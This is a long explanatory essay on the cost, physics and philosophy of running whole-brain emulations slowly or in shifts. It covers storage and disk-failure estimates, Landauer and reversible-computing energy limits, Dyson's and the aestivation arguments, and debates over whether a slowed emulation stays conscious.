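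Much of the speed in current practice comes from shortcuts that a brain doesn't allow:

- **Empty space.** *Aquifer* (2026) examined snapshots of small virtual machines (programs that imitate whole computers) and found that on average 82.8% of the memory pages contained only zeros. NVIDIA shrank one checkpoint from about 190 gibibytes to 6 by dropping a buffer that was still unused. A compact brain state has no such slack.
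- **Loading only what the next task needs.** *LooseLeaf* (2026) gets a data scientist's session ready in a median of 0.71 seconds by restoring only the data that the next piece of code uses, against an estimated 2.5 to 4.4 seconds for the whole session. At seven impulses per second, most of Ruth's neurons would need their synapses almost immediately. Neurons that rarely fire could wait a little.
- **Recomputing instead of storing.** A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has read. As *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) notes, the operator can either store this cache or compute it again from the text, and *MatKV* (2025) offers a "ten-day rule" for when storing is cheaper. Nobody can recompute Ruth from a text. The nearest equivalent is to take an older copy of her and rerun everything since, with the same inputs.

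When a program needs a lot of cached data for a short piece of work, loading the data can take most of the time. According to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), a 50-gigabyte cache takes 15 milliseconds to read from a graphics processor's own memory and 800 milliseconds from the computer's main memory. In some cases the transfer took 99% of the response time, and the processors drew on average only 28% of their rated power. Flash storage was worse still in *Tutti* (2026), where processors were idle for more than 70% of the response time and recomputing the data could be quicker than loading it. These cases are small-scale versions of running an emulation for one minute at a time. Brain simulation has the same problem, since *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) finds that the time to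 set up a network hardly matters in long runs but can become a bottleneck in short ones.

Saved programs are also limited in where and when they can resume. A checkpoint made by Stoyanov and colleagues' system on four A100 processors won't restore on eight, or on four of another type. After 2,700 years there will probably be no matching machine, so the operator would have to save people in a format that doesn't depend on the hardware. NVIDIA's system resumes a program at the exact instruction where it stopped, but it can't save open network connections, so the program has to close them first. Similarly, if Ruth is on the phone to somebody on another machine, the operator has to pause them both together or wait until she hangs up. Ending each spell while she sleeps would avoid most such problems.

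### Keeping people intact for 2,700 years

No disk will last through the pause between Ruth's one-day spells. If the operator replaces the disks every five years, it will have to copy her about 550 times before she next wakes. The $8,100 a year includes the replacement disks, but it doesn't cover failures or errors.

Suppose 1% of disks fail each year, roughly the rate in large data centres, and refilling a replacement takes 33 hours. With two copies of each of eight billion people, both copies of the same piece would fail within those 33 hours about 200,000 times a year, and each time somebody would permanently lose 3% of their state. Over a 2,700-year pause, this would affect about one person in fifteen. A third copy would reduce the number affected to about a dozen people a year.

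The operator can cut the state into ten pieces and compute four more from them, so that any ten of the fourteen are enough to rebuild the original. This protects against the loss of any four pieces and takes 40% more storage, whereas keeping three copies would triple the storage.

These calculations assume that disks fail independently. A fire, a faulty batch of disks or a bug in the copying software could destroy many pieces at once, and over thousands of years I expect such accidents to matter more than ordinary wear. Keeping copies in distant places and on different kinds of hardware would help.

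Disks also return errors without failing outright. Manufacturers of data-centre disks typically allow for one unreadable sector in every 10^15 bits read, so reading Ruth once might turn up eight. At 42 bits per synapse, eight sectors describe about 6,000 synapses, or one in 30 billion. She would hardly notice their loss, but damage to an index that tells the program where everything else is could be far more serious. The usual remedy is to store a checksum (a short number computed from the data) with each block, read everything regularly, and repair any block that no longer matches. Checking everyone once a year would occupy each disk for only 33 hours a year, but over a 2,700-year pause the system would read Ruth 2,700 times before loading her.

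Other storage media would need different care. Flash memory loses its charge if left without power for too long, and manufacturers usually rate tape for about thirty years. Because a paused person's state doesn't change, the operator could also use a write-once medium such as etched glass, if one turned out to last for millennia.

Running slowly takes the same number of disk-years, but the drives fail while Ruth is running. Between one midnight and the next, about 900 of her drives would fail if flash failed as often as disk. The program would have to replace each one from a spare copy without disturbing her. A machine running at full human speed would also break down often because it has so many parts. Stoyanov and colleagues cite a training run on 16,000 graphics processors that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per processor, a machine with 12,500 would break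 down about six times during Ruth's day, and each time the operator would have to go back to a recent copy and rerun the lost minutes.

### Who is awake with whom

If everyone runs slowly, everyone is awake at once and anyone can talk to anyone. A signal that takes four hours to reach Neptune arrives after about 15 milliseconds of subjective time, so the hardware could be spread across the solar system without making conversation awkward. Common waking also keeps everyone awake at the same time, but people run at human speed and so experience the full signal delay.

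If people run in shifts, Ruth's shift has 8,000 people. Her family and friends would fit easily, but their families and friends might not. If she knows 500 people and each of them knows 500 others, those others could number up to 250,000, about thirty times the size of her shift. Some friends will therefore be in different shifts, however the operator divides people.

Those friends could still write to each other. Suppose Ruth sends a letter to her brother Tom, whose group runs later in the cycle, before she goes to sleep. He reads it and answers during his day, and the reply is waiting when she wakes up. Some 2,700 years have passed by then, but to both of them it's an overnight letter. They could also meet if the operator left Ruth out of her own group's next turn and ran her with Tom's group instead. To her neighbours, she would be away for a day.

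Events shared by everyone are harder to arrange. Humanity could not all watch a live broadcast or vote in a general election on the same day. People would also wake to far more news. After Ruth goes to sleep, 999,999 other groups live through a day, one after another, before she wakes, and each can build on what the previous group did. She might find that a debate she followed last night has since gone through a million rounds.

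An operator who wanted larger groups could have them quite cheaply by combining shifts with slow running. A hundred times as many people can be awake at once if each runs at a hundredth of human speed. The total computing stays the same, but a hundred times as many states need fast memory. The slower the group runs, the cheaper that memory can be:

| Awake at once | Speed while awake | Running state sits in | Cost per person per year |
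|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 | Graphics memory | $8,110 |
| 800,000 | 1/100 | Ordinary memory | $8,260 |
| 8 million | 1/1,000 | Fast flash | $8,700 |
| 80 million | 1/10,000 | Fast flash | $14,100 |
| 8 billion | 1/1,000,000 | Ordinary flash | $151,000 |
| 8 billion, common waking | 1 | Graphics memory | $7 million |

Going from a town of 8,000 to a city of 8 million adds about 7% to the cost. Running at a thousandth of human speed also makes loading less of a burden, because an hour of subjective time then takes 1,000 hours of real time, and 2,000 seconds of loading and saving is less than 0.1% of that.

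## Does slower or later computation use less energy per thought?

A day of Ruth's life takes the same amount of computing at any speed, but the energy each operation uses, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends on how fast the hardware works and how cold its surroundings are. An operator might therefore use less energy for the same day of life by running the hardware slowly or by waiting until the universe is colder.

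### Slowing an ordinary chip

An ordinary chip represents a bit by whether a tiny capacitor holds charge. Charging the capacitor and emptying it again turns this much energy into heat:

$$E_{\text{switch}} = C V^2$$

Here *C* is the capacitor's capacity for charge and *V* is the voltage. The clock speed isn't in the formula, but it affects the voltage the chip needs. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages, so a chip can use a lower voltage if its clock is slower. Halving the voltage cuts the energy per switch to a quarter.

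The gain soon runs out. Below a few tenths of a volt, transistors can't reliably tell on from off. They also leak a little current when they are off, and the leak continues for as long as the chip has power. An operation that takes ten times as long leaks for ten times as long. Here is how this works out for an imaginary chip that loses 10% of its energy to leakage at full speed:

| Clock speed | Voltage | Switching energy per operation | Leakage per operation | Total |
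|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 51 | 15 | 66 |
| 1/4 | 0.6 | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 23 | 50 | 73 |
| 1/100 | 0.5 | 23 | 500 | 523 |

Of these speeds, a quarter of full speed is the most efficient, using 44% less energy per operation than full speed. At a hundredth of full speed, the chip uses more than five times as much energy per operation as at full speed. The numbers differ for real chips, but they also have a most efficient speed, which is far above a thousandth of normal.

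An operator who wanted Ruth to live at a thousandth of human speed would give her a thousandth as many chips, or let her share a machine with other people, rather than slow the chips that much. Each operation, and so each of her thoughts, would then use as much energy as before. To save energy per thought, the operator has to slow the chips themselves, and then needs more of them to do the same amount of thinking in the same time. AI chips currently cost much more than the electricity they use, so this usually costs more than it saves.

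### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases, however its makers design it:

$$E_{\text{min}} = kT\ln 2$$

*T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9×10^-21 joules. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* says that contemporary computers use about a million times as much energy per bit.

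If each of Ruth's 10^18 operations per second erased a single bit, the limit for running her at human speed would be 2.9 milliwatts. Eighty years of her life would take about two kilowatt-hours. But multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many logic gates, most of which erase information. With a thousand erasures per operation, the limit rises to 2.9 watts.

The Landauer limit doesn't depend on speed. It does depend on temperature, but putting the computer in a freezer won't help. Suppose the computer is at temperature *T*<sub>c</sub> and the room outside the freezer is at *T*<sub>h</sub>. Erasing a bit releases *kT*<sub>c</sub> ln 2 of heat inside the freezer, and even a perfect refrigerator needs energy to pump that heat out into the room. The total is

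$$kT_c\ln 2 + kT_c\ln 2\left(\frac{T_h}{T_c}-1\right) = kT_h\ln 2$$

which is what the erasure would have cost at room temperature. To benefit from the cold, the operator has to move somewhere cold. In deep space the only unavoidable warmth comes from the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, which is now just under 3 K. There the Landauer limit is about a hundred times lower than in a warm room.

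### Computing without erasing

A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid the limit, but ordinary arithmetic erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the answer, 4. The answer doesn't reveal the original numbers, which could also have been 1 and 3. Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every operation, but decided that the records would fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that the machine could run the calculation forward, copy the result, and then run the calculation backward, which clears the record without erasing information. This takes twice as long as an ordinary computation, and the record can fill a lot of memory until the machine clears it. In 1989 Bennett found a version that needs much less memory but takes longer.

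Reversible computing, as engineers call this, still wastes some energy through something like friction. Suppose a circuit charges a capacitor gradually, over a time *t*, through a wire of resistance *R*. The current is *CV*/*t*, and the wire turns the square of the current, times *R*, times *t*, into heat:

$$E_{\text{loss}} = \left(\frac{CV}{t}\right)^2 R\,t = \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

A reversible circuit that takes twice as long loses half as much energy. In Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, the computer scientist Michael Frank calls it "conventional wisdom" that the loss is proportional to speed, though the article is about a proposed design that might do better. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated exactly how a reversible computer's heat depends on its speed. She has since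 co-founded Vaire Computing to make a commercial reversible chip.

Brain emulation, as normally programmed, erases a lot of information. When one of Ruth's simulated neurons fires, for example, the program resets its voltage, and the old voltage can't be recovered from the new state. To run her reversibly, the machine could simulate one second of her life while recording everything it overwrites, copy her new state, and then simulate the same second backward to clear the record. This would leave her state from the start of that second, which is no longer needed and cannot always be computed from the new one. Erasing it would erase at most 8×10^15 bits, compared with 10^18 if every operation erased a bit.

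This method reduces erasures 125-fold, but it doubles the computing and needs up to 125 petabytes of temporary memory for the record. Longer stretches would reduce erasures further but need even more memory. Bennett's 1989 method would reduce the memory needed but require more computing.

Reversing a computation is more complicated when an emulation talks to other people. Hanson (1992), in *Reversible Agents*, asked whether programs that run indefinitely, watching the world and talking to each other, must erase more information than programs that take an input and return an answer. If Ruth says something to Tom during a stretch that the machine later reverses, the machine has to reverse the message too. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes reversible emulations coordinating to reverse their messages to each other within an agreed period.

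### How slow is too slow?

Slower reversible hardware wastes less energy per operation but also does fewer operations a year, so the operator needs more of it. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, worked out the best compromise. Let *r* be the speed of the hardware, *p* the yearly cost of owning a processor, and *q* a constant for the price of energy and cooling. The number of operations is proportional to *r*. The energy bill is proportional to *r*², because a faster processor does more operations and wastes more on each. The cost per operation is therefore

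$$\frac{p + q r^2}{r} = \frac{p}{r} + q r$$

The cost per operation is lowest at *r* = √(*p*/*q*), where the operator spends as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. At half that speed each operation costs 25% more, at a tenth it costs about five times as much, and at a thousandth it costs 500 times as much. If energy became a hundred times more expensive compared with hardware, the best speed would fall only tenfold.

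The best speed for the hardware doesn't depend on how fast Ruth lives. An operator who wants her to average a millionth of human speed should still run each processor at √(*p*/*q*) and share it among more people. This doesn't account for storing her state.

Even if hardware were free, running it ever more slowly would eventually waste energy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that if errors occur at a constant rate per year, a slower machine makes more of them per operation. Correcting errors means erasing bits, which uses energy. As the machine slows, it loses less energy to friction per operation but uses more to correct errors, so here too there is a speed that uses the least energy per operation.

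### Dyson's cold, slow life

In his 1979 paper *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could last forever on a finite supply of energy in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a creature's parts are arranged, not on what they are made of, so life could move into any suitable material.

Dyson then proposed a scaling hypothesis. Imagine copying a creature so that every energy in the copy is smaller by some factor, say a hundred, and putting the copy in surroundings a hundred times colder. In quantum mechanics, systems with smaller energies change more slowly in proportion, so the copy does everything a hundred times more slowly. Dyson assumed that it would be alive and subjectively identical to the original. (He didn't mean that a cold lizard works this way. A lizard's metabolism falls exponentially as it cools,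 while Dyson's copy has a new body built for the cold.)

If the hypothesis holds, subjective time depends on temperature. Dyson wrote

$$u = f\int \theta\,dt$$

where *u* counts "moments of consciousness", *θ* is the creature's temperature, *t* is clock time, and *f* is 1/300 per kelvin per second. A creature at 300 K has one moment per second, and a creature at 3 K has one every 100 seconds.

Each moment also produces a certain amount of entropy, a measure of disorder that can be counted in bits. Dyson called this amount *Q*. A human body gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which comes to some 10^23 bits per one-second moment. The power a creature needs is

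$$m = kfQ\theta^2$$

A creature at 3 K needs one ten-thousandth as much power as one at 300 K. A factor of 100 comes from living more slowly, and the other factor of 100 comes from using less energy for each moment of experience.

Getting rid of the heat is harder in the cold. Dyson showed that the most a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, whereas the creature's heat output falls only with the square. Below some temperature, the creature can't cool itself quickly enough. His solution was hibernation. If the creature has a duty cycle of *g* but its radiator works all the time, then

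$$u = f\int g\theta\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad m = kfQg\theta^2$$

Dividing the power by the rate at which moments occur gives the energy per moment:

$$\frac{kfQg\theta^2}{fg\theta} = kQ\theta$$

The duty cycle *g* cancels out. Pausing a mind 99.9% of the time cuts its average power a thousandfold, but each moment it experiences takes as much energy as before. Only a lower temperature or a smaller *Q* reduces the energy per moment. This result combines two relations that Freese and Kinney state separately in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. Each moment produces entropy *Q*, and each unit of entropy produced at temperature *T* takes *kT* of energy.

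Pauses can still save energy indirectly by letting the machine run at a lower temperature. An ordinary radiator gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and the heat from each erasure is proportional to temperature, so the number of erasures per second the radiator can support is proportional to the cube of its temperature. Suppose Ruth's machine works at the Landauer limit and has a radiator just big enough for human speed at 300 K. If she averages a thousandth of human speed, the same radiator can run at 30 K, and each thought takes a tenth of the energy. At a millionth of human speed, the temperature approaches 3 K and the energy per thought approaches a hundredth. The saving is the same whether she runs slowly all the time or in short spells, as long as the machine can hold the heat from each spell until the radiator gets rid of it.

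Dyson's value of *Q* covers the whole body, so an emulation wouldn't need one that large. Ruth at 10^18 erasures per second has a *Q* about a hundred thousand times smaller. A digital machine also doesn't have to slow down in proportion as it gets colder, because the operator can choose its speed and temperature separately.

### Forever on a few hours of sunlight

Dyson's plan for living forever was to let the temperature and the duty cycle each fall in proportion to *t*^-α, where *t* is the age of the universe. The rate of subjective time then falls as *t*^-2α, and its total over all future time is infinite if α is at most 1/2. Power falls as *t*^-3α, and the total energy used is finite if α is more than 1/3. Dyson chose α = 3/8, which meets both conditions.

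With that choice, power falls as *t*^-9/8. Adding it up from now to the infinite future gives

$$E = 8\,m_0 t_0$$

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is today's power and *t*<sub>0</sub> the present age of the universe. An endless life therefore takes as much energy as running at today's power for about 110 billion years. The subjective time comes more and more slowly: each time the total doubles, the universe has become sixteen times older.

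For a society as complex as humanity, Dyson took *Q* to be 10^33 bits and got a total of 6×10^30 joules, which he said was about what the Sun radiates in eight hours. The Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 watts, so his total is about 4.4 hours of sunlight. Recalculating with his *Q* and a universe 13.8 billion years old gives about ten hours, and using eight billion people at 200 watts each gives about four. All of these totals are very small for an infinite future, and they differ because of rounding.

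### Why the plan probably fails

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The following year *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by the physicists Krauss and Starkman, argued that Dyson's plan would fail in such a universe. If the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space, then space never cools below a certain temperature. Since each moment takes *kQθ* of energy and *θ* can't fall below that temperature, a finite supply of energy is enough for only a finite number of moments.

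Krauss and Starkman also thought that hibernation would fail in any expanding universe, because something has to wake the sleeper. An alarm clock uses power while it waits and must shed heat, so it faces the same limits as the sleeper. It will also break eventually, and if everyone is asleep, nobody can repair it.

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection concerns finite machines. A creature with limited memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, which gives off heat. Each erasure leaves the creature in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only a finite number of lower states to move to. The creature could avoid erasing by shuffling the same data forever, but Krauss and Starkman didn't count that as life.

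Freese and Kinney replied in 2002 that the minimum temperature is permanent only if the cosmological constant is in fact constant. If the energy driving the acceleration fades quickly enough, the minimum keeps falling and Dyson's plan can work. They also doubted the argument about finite states, because new, lower states might keep becoming available as the universe expands, but they called this reasoning speculative. They agreed that memory is finite, and concluded that life might go on forever but no individual could.

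Dyson argued with Krauss and Starkman by email for two years about whether life can last forever. In Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, he concluded that both sides were right under different assumptions, because life can't last forever if it is digital but may if it is analog, meaning that it stores information in continuously varying quantities. His 1979 paper had already suggested using the angle between two stars as a memory, since the angle can be measured to more digits as the universe expands. Ruth is a digital program, so by Dyson's account her life has to end.

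These limits are very far off. Krauss and Starkman estimated that creatures with a metabolism like ours could in principle survive for more than 10^50 years on the energy available.

### Would it pay to wait?

Even if life can't be endless, waiting might allow more of it. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested this as a reason why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may be aestivating, or lying dormant through a hot period, until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. The background radiation is now at about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen to the minimum set by the cosmological constant, which they put at 2.67×10^-30 K. By the Landauer formula, a joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it is today. The civilisation would be paused, so it wouldn't experience the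 wait.

Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the practical gain would be smaller. Near the final temperature, a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Their more realistic machine runs at 10^-8 K, which the cosmic background will reach in around 270 billion years. It would still use about 300 million times less energy per bit erased than a machine at 3 K.

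Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (the Bennett who invented the backward-running method) replied that the argument misidentifies what limits computation. The Landauer formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit when the computer dumps the disorder into surroundings at temperature *T*. But the computer can put the disorder into anything that isn't already at maximum disorder. In doing so it uses up negentropy, the gap between how disordered something is and how disordered it could become. Erasing one bit of data takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky.

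For example, an ideal engine running between a litre of water at 360 K and another at 280 K could power erasures until both litres reached the same temperature. If they finish at 320 K, their entropy has gone up by about 66 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase 7×10^24 bits. At 10^18 erasures per second, that would run Ruth at human speed for 80 days. The calculation doesn't involve the cosmic background, so the litres could still power the same number of erasures after being sealed for a trillion years.

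The universe today is full of things at different temperatures, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the temperature differences within it. Sandberg and colleagues would then be right, and the number of erasures left would depend on how cold the background had become. Bennett and colleagues admit that both sides rely on a simplified model of the background radiation.

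The physics in the rebuttal is convincing, but it assumes an ideal operator. An operator that radiates its waste heat into space must use at least the Landauer limit of energy, at today's temperature, for each bit it erases, and it loses whatever it could have gained by waiting. To avoid that loss, it would need nearly perfect engines and somewhere to store the entropy.

### A finite number of lives

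For people who live ordinary lifespans, all these savings apply to a very small amount of energy. Running eight billion people for eighty years at 200 watts each would take 4×10^21 joules, which the Sun gives off in about ten microseconds. Present chips would need far more than 200 watts per person, so better hardware could save much more energy than waiting could. Once hardware reached 200 watts per person, waiting 1.4 trillion years could save at most those 4×10^21 joules. An operator that waited without collecting and storing the Sun's energy would lose vastly more than it saved.

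Most of Krauss and Starkman's objections don't apply on this scale either. The operator, who is awake and can repair things, serves as Ruth's alarm clock. A pause of 2,700 years is far too short for memory or the temperature of empty space to become a problem.

An operator may instead have a fixed stock of energy and want to keep people going as long as possible. If each person uses 200 watts at 300 K, one hour of the Sun's output would give eight billion people 27 billion subjective years each. At 3 K, it would give them a hundred times as many. Slowing or pausing everyone would spread those years over more clock time, but it would add to the total only if it let the machines run colder or with less friction.

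## Does a slowed or interrupted emulation still have a continuous experience?

These calculations treat a subjective year as a number of steps, about 3×10^11 for Ruth. Whether anyone experiences those steps as a continuous year depends on whether Ruth could tell that the operator had slowed or interrupted her, and on whether she experiences anything at all. Under conditions that an operator could meet, she fairly clearly could not tell. Whether she experiences anything is an open problem in the philosophy of mind, but on most views slowing her makes little difference to the answer.

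### Could Ruth notice?

Write *S*<sub>n</sub> for Ruth's state after *n* steps, including her simulated surroundings, and *I*<sub>n</sub> for anything that reaches her from outside the simulation at that step. The program computes

$$S_{n+1} = F(S_n, I_n)$$

Two runs that start from the same state and receive the same inputs at the same steps match at every step until midnight, even if one takes a day and the other takes a thousand days.

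To notice something is to change in some way. If Ruth noticed a jump in time, she would have a thought about it, perhaps feel alarmed or say something, and remember it later. In an emulation, all of that is part of the state. Since the states match, Ruth in the slow run can't have a thought that Ruth in the fast run lacks. If she complains that the morning is dragging, she makes the same complaint in both runs.

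Ruth can't detect the slowdown from her body either, because her heartbeat, her hunger and her sense of how long ago she put the kettle on all come from simulated processes that slow down with everything else. After a pause, she finishes the word she was saying, because her simulated body and surroundings stopped when she did. A pause therefore leaves less trace than a night's sleep or a general anaesthetic. People who wake from an anaesthetic feel groggy and find that the light has changed, because their bodies and the room carried on while they were unconscious.

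The argument holds only if her surroundings slow down as much as she does, she has no access to an outside clock, and the operator restores her state exactly after every pause.

Contact with the outside world breaks the first two. If Ruth runs at a thousandth of human speed with a live camera feed and a telephone, she sees the minute hand of a real clock go round every 3.6 seconds and the sun come up every minute and a half. She can work out her speed factor from the clock. A caller's five-second greeting reaches her as a five-millisecond burst, at frequencies far too high for her to hear. If the operator runs her in batches instead, the feed looks normal for an hour and then jumps ahead by nearly six weeks.

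The operator could hide some of this. Software could record the greeting and play it back at Ruth's speed, and the only clue in a letter would be its date. A conversation is harder to disguise, because the caller has to wait almost 17 minutes for each second of her reply. If her brother Tom runs at human speed, he will age two years and nine months between one of her mornings and the next. The operator would have to forge evidence systematically to keep the truth from someone who reads the news and knows people outside.

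The third condition is less strict in practice than in the proof. Different processors may round numbers differently in the last digit, and a brain-like network can amplify that difference until individual neurons fire at different moments. Ruth's afternoon would then differ slightly from the one she would otherwise have had, but she wouldn't notice, because she can't compare the two. She might notice a cruder error. If the operator lost the impulses in transit between her neurons, she might feel a jolt on waking, though nobody knows whether she would.

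An operator who hides the outside time from Ruth can slow her by any amount without her finding out. But a spreadsheet can't notice a pause either, so Ruth's inability to notice one is no reason to think that she experiences her day.

### Why functionalists expect her to be conscious

Functionalism is roughly the view that a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists go further and hold that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. If they are right, Ruth is conscious even when she runs at a thousandth of human speed, because the computation is the same as at full speed.

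The best-known argument for a view of this kind is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. He calls this organisational invariance. He imagines a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the all-silicon person has no experience, then their experience either vanished when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron or faded gradually while they went on sincerely describing colours as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both very implausible.

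Chalmers's second scenario adds a switch that connects the person's brain either to a part made of neurons or to its silicon duplicate. If the two parts produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience change from red to blue and back again, and the person would never remark on it. Chalmers thinks that is very implausible too.

Neither scenario is about speed, and one careful definition of a functional duplicate would exclude Ruth at a thousandth of human speed, because it requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at corresponding times. But the same reasoning applies to slowing her down. Suppose the operator slows her smoothly from human speed to a thousandth of it while she drinks her coffee. If experience needed some minimum speed, hers would fade or vanish partway through the cup, yet she would keep saying how good it tasted.

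It is also hard to see why continuous experience would require a particular speed. If Ruth shares a processor with other people, the machine can carry out each of her steps as quickly as before and then wait longer until the next one. Her program already runs in separate steps at human speed, and the chip does nothing between the ticks of its clock, so slowing her down lengthens the waits without introducing a new kind of event.

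Critics of Chalmers have mostly attacked the idea that people would notice a change in their experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it absurd that introspection could miss a real difference in experience. The philosopher Ned Block makes the related objection that the replacement story assumes what it sets out to prove. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, it changes as the neurons are replaced, whether or not the person can tell. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) goes further, holding that the gap in the switching argument can't be closed.

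These objections are stronger when applied to speed. The state argument guarantees that Ruth will praise her coffee in the slow run if she praises it in the fast one, so her praise is no evidence that she tastes it. Functionalists can still argue that it would be odd for someone to be so wrong about her own present experience, and that no speed is a plausible threshold below which experience would stop. The second argument is stronger.

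The surgeon's chips might also be impossible to make. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through cell membranes, and some apparently fire to clear away their own metabolic waste. A chip that did exactly what such a neuron does would need to detect the gas and have a metabolism of its own. This doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which doesn't claim that silicon duplicates are possible. As Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons to have the right organisation. An emulation doesn't have to plug into living tissue, so it can simulate the gas and the waste, though this takes more computation. But the half-replaced brains on which the argument depends may be physically impossible, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from them.

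### The man who counts to ten

The best-known test of an interrupted mind comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which even the richest simulated people run seventeen times slower than the outside world. Paul Durham makes a simulated Copy of himself and has it count aloud while he computes its states with longer and longer gaps between them, then in reverse order, then scrambled, then in fragments spread over computers around the world. The Copy reports an ordinary count each time.

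Durham infers from this what the novel calls the dust theory. If the order and location of the computation make no difference to the Copy, perhaps no computer is necessary. The right states might occur by chance, scattered through the universe like dust, and whoever they describe would still experience them in the right order.

This looks like a reason to reject slow running from the start. Someone who accepts that Ruth's steps can be a second apart, or a year, or more than three hundred years (as at the bottom of Hanson's range), may seem to have no grounds for objecting when the steps are out of order or in different galaxies.

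There are grounds, though, for treating slow running differently from reverse order. When Ruth runs slowly, the machine computes each state from the one before, however long it waits, so the chain of causes is intact. Reverse order requires the later states first, and Egan admits in *The Dust Theory*, a page of questions and answers on his website, that computing the Copy's state ten seconds ahead would almost certainly be impossible without computing thousands of states in between. A reader told him of Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in a simple grid-based simulation called the Game of Life, but he doubts it would help with a human body. He suggests instead computing the intermediate states in a disguised encoding, then writing them out in the usual form in whatever order Durham likes. But then the machine has already been through the ten seconds once,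 in the right order. A functionalist can say that the experience happened then, and that the scrambled version is only a record of it.

Egan also agrees that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state is determined in advance and it would say that it had counted to ten regardless.

Some readers have objected to Egan that the dust theory has no causal chain. He replies that, according to the theory, causality is only correlation between states. Anyone who accepts that account of causality has the same problem with minds running at normal speed. Egan himself doesn't take the theory very seriously because, if every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in an orderly universe like ours by billions to one. One participant in *Getting over dust theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, ignores the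 theory because nobody can interact with a mind whose states are scattered through space and time. That reason doesn't apply to Ruth, because the operator can talk to her as soon as it resumes her.

Someone can therefore accept that a slowed emulation has a continuous experience and still think the order of its steps matters. Where the steps run would then seem to matter little, but only in the sense that the next step could run on a different machine.

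Arnold Zuboff's 1981 short story "The Story of a Brain" raises the same worry about neurons. Scientists keep a dying man's brain alive in a bath and feed it signals that give him wonderful experiences. When an accident splits the brain in two, they keep the halves apart and attach a device to each one that supplies exactly the signals it would have received from the other. They then keep dividing the brain until every neuron has its own bath and device. But if the signals don't have to come from the other neurons, it is hard to say why the neurons should have to be the same ones, fire at the same time, or be in any particular place. Neurons all over the world are already firing in every sort of pattern, so the man's experiences ought to occur without the scientists' help, which would make their project pointless.

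The obvious step to reject is the introduction of the first pair of devices. From then on, each half of the brain fires because of a device whose output happens to match the other half's, rather than because of the other half itself. Running an emulation slowly never makes that substitution. But an operator could save all 864 million states of Ruth's day, some 10^24 bytes in total, and later load them into the machine one after another. On a causal view, this playback would not be a second day of experience, because each state would come from the recording and not from the state before it.

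Functionalists who give this reply need more reason to think Ruth is conscious when she runs slowly than the fact that she would say the same things, since the states in the playback contain the same thoughts and remarks as the original. They have to hold that causal organisation matters in itself, even where it makes no difference to anything she says.

### Seth's argument from time

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the fullest recent case that time does matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted the article together with replies from other researchers. One of his arguments concerns the property of programs that makes it possible to run them slowly.

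In the standard theory of computation, an algorithm is a sequence of steps, and only their order matters. Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay in Noema, that there could be "a microsecond or a million years" between two steps and it would still be the same computation. Brain activity is tied to physical time in a way that an algorithm isn't, because living cells have to work continuously to hold off decay. A neuron that stopped for a day would be dead, whereas a file can wait on a disk. Seth adds that experience also seems to flow rather than stutter from one state to the next. If consciousness depends on anything that happens in continuous time, an account that includes only the order of the steps is missing something consciousness needs.

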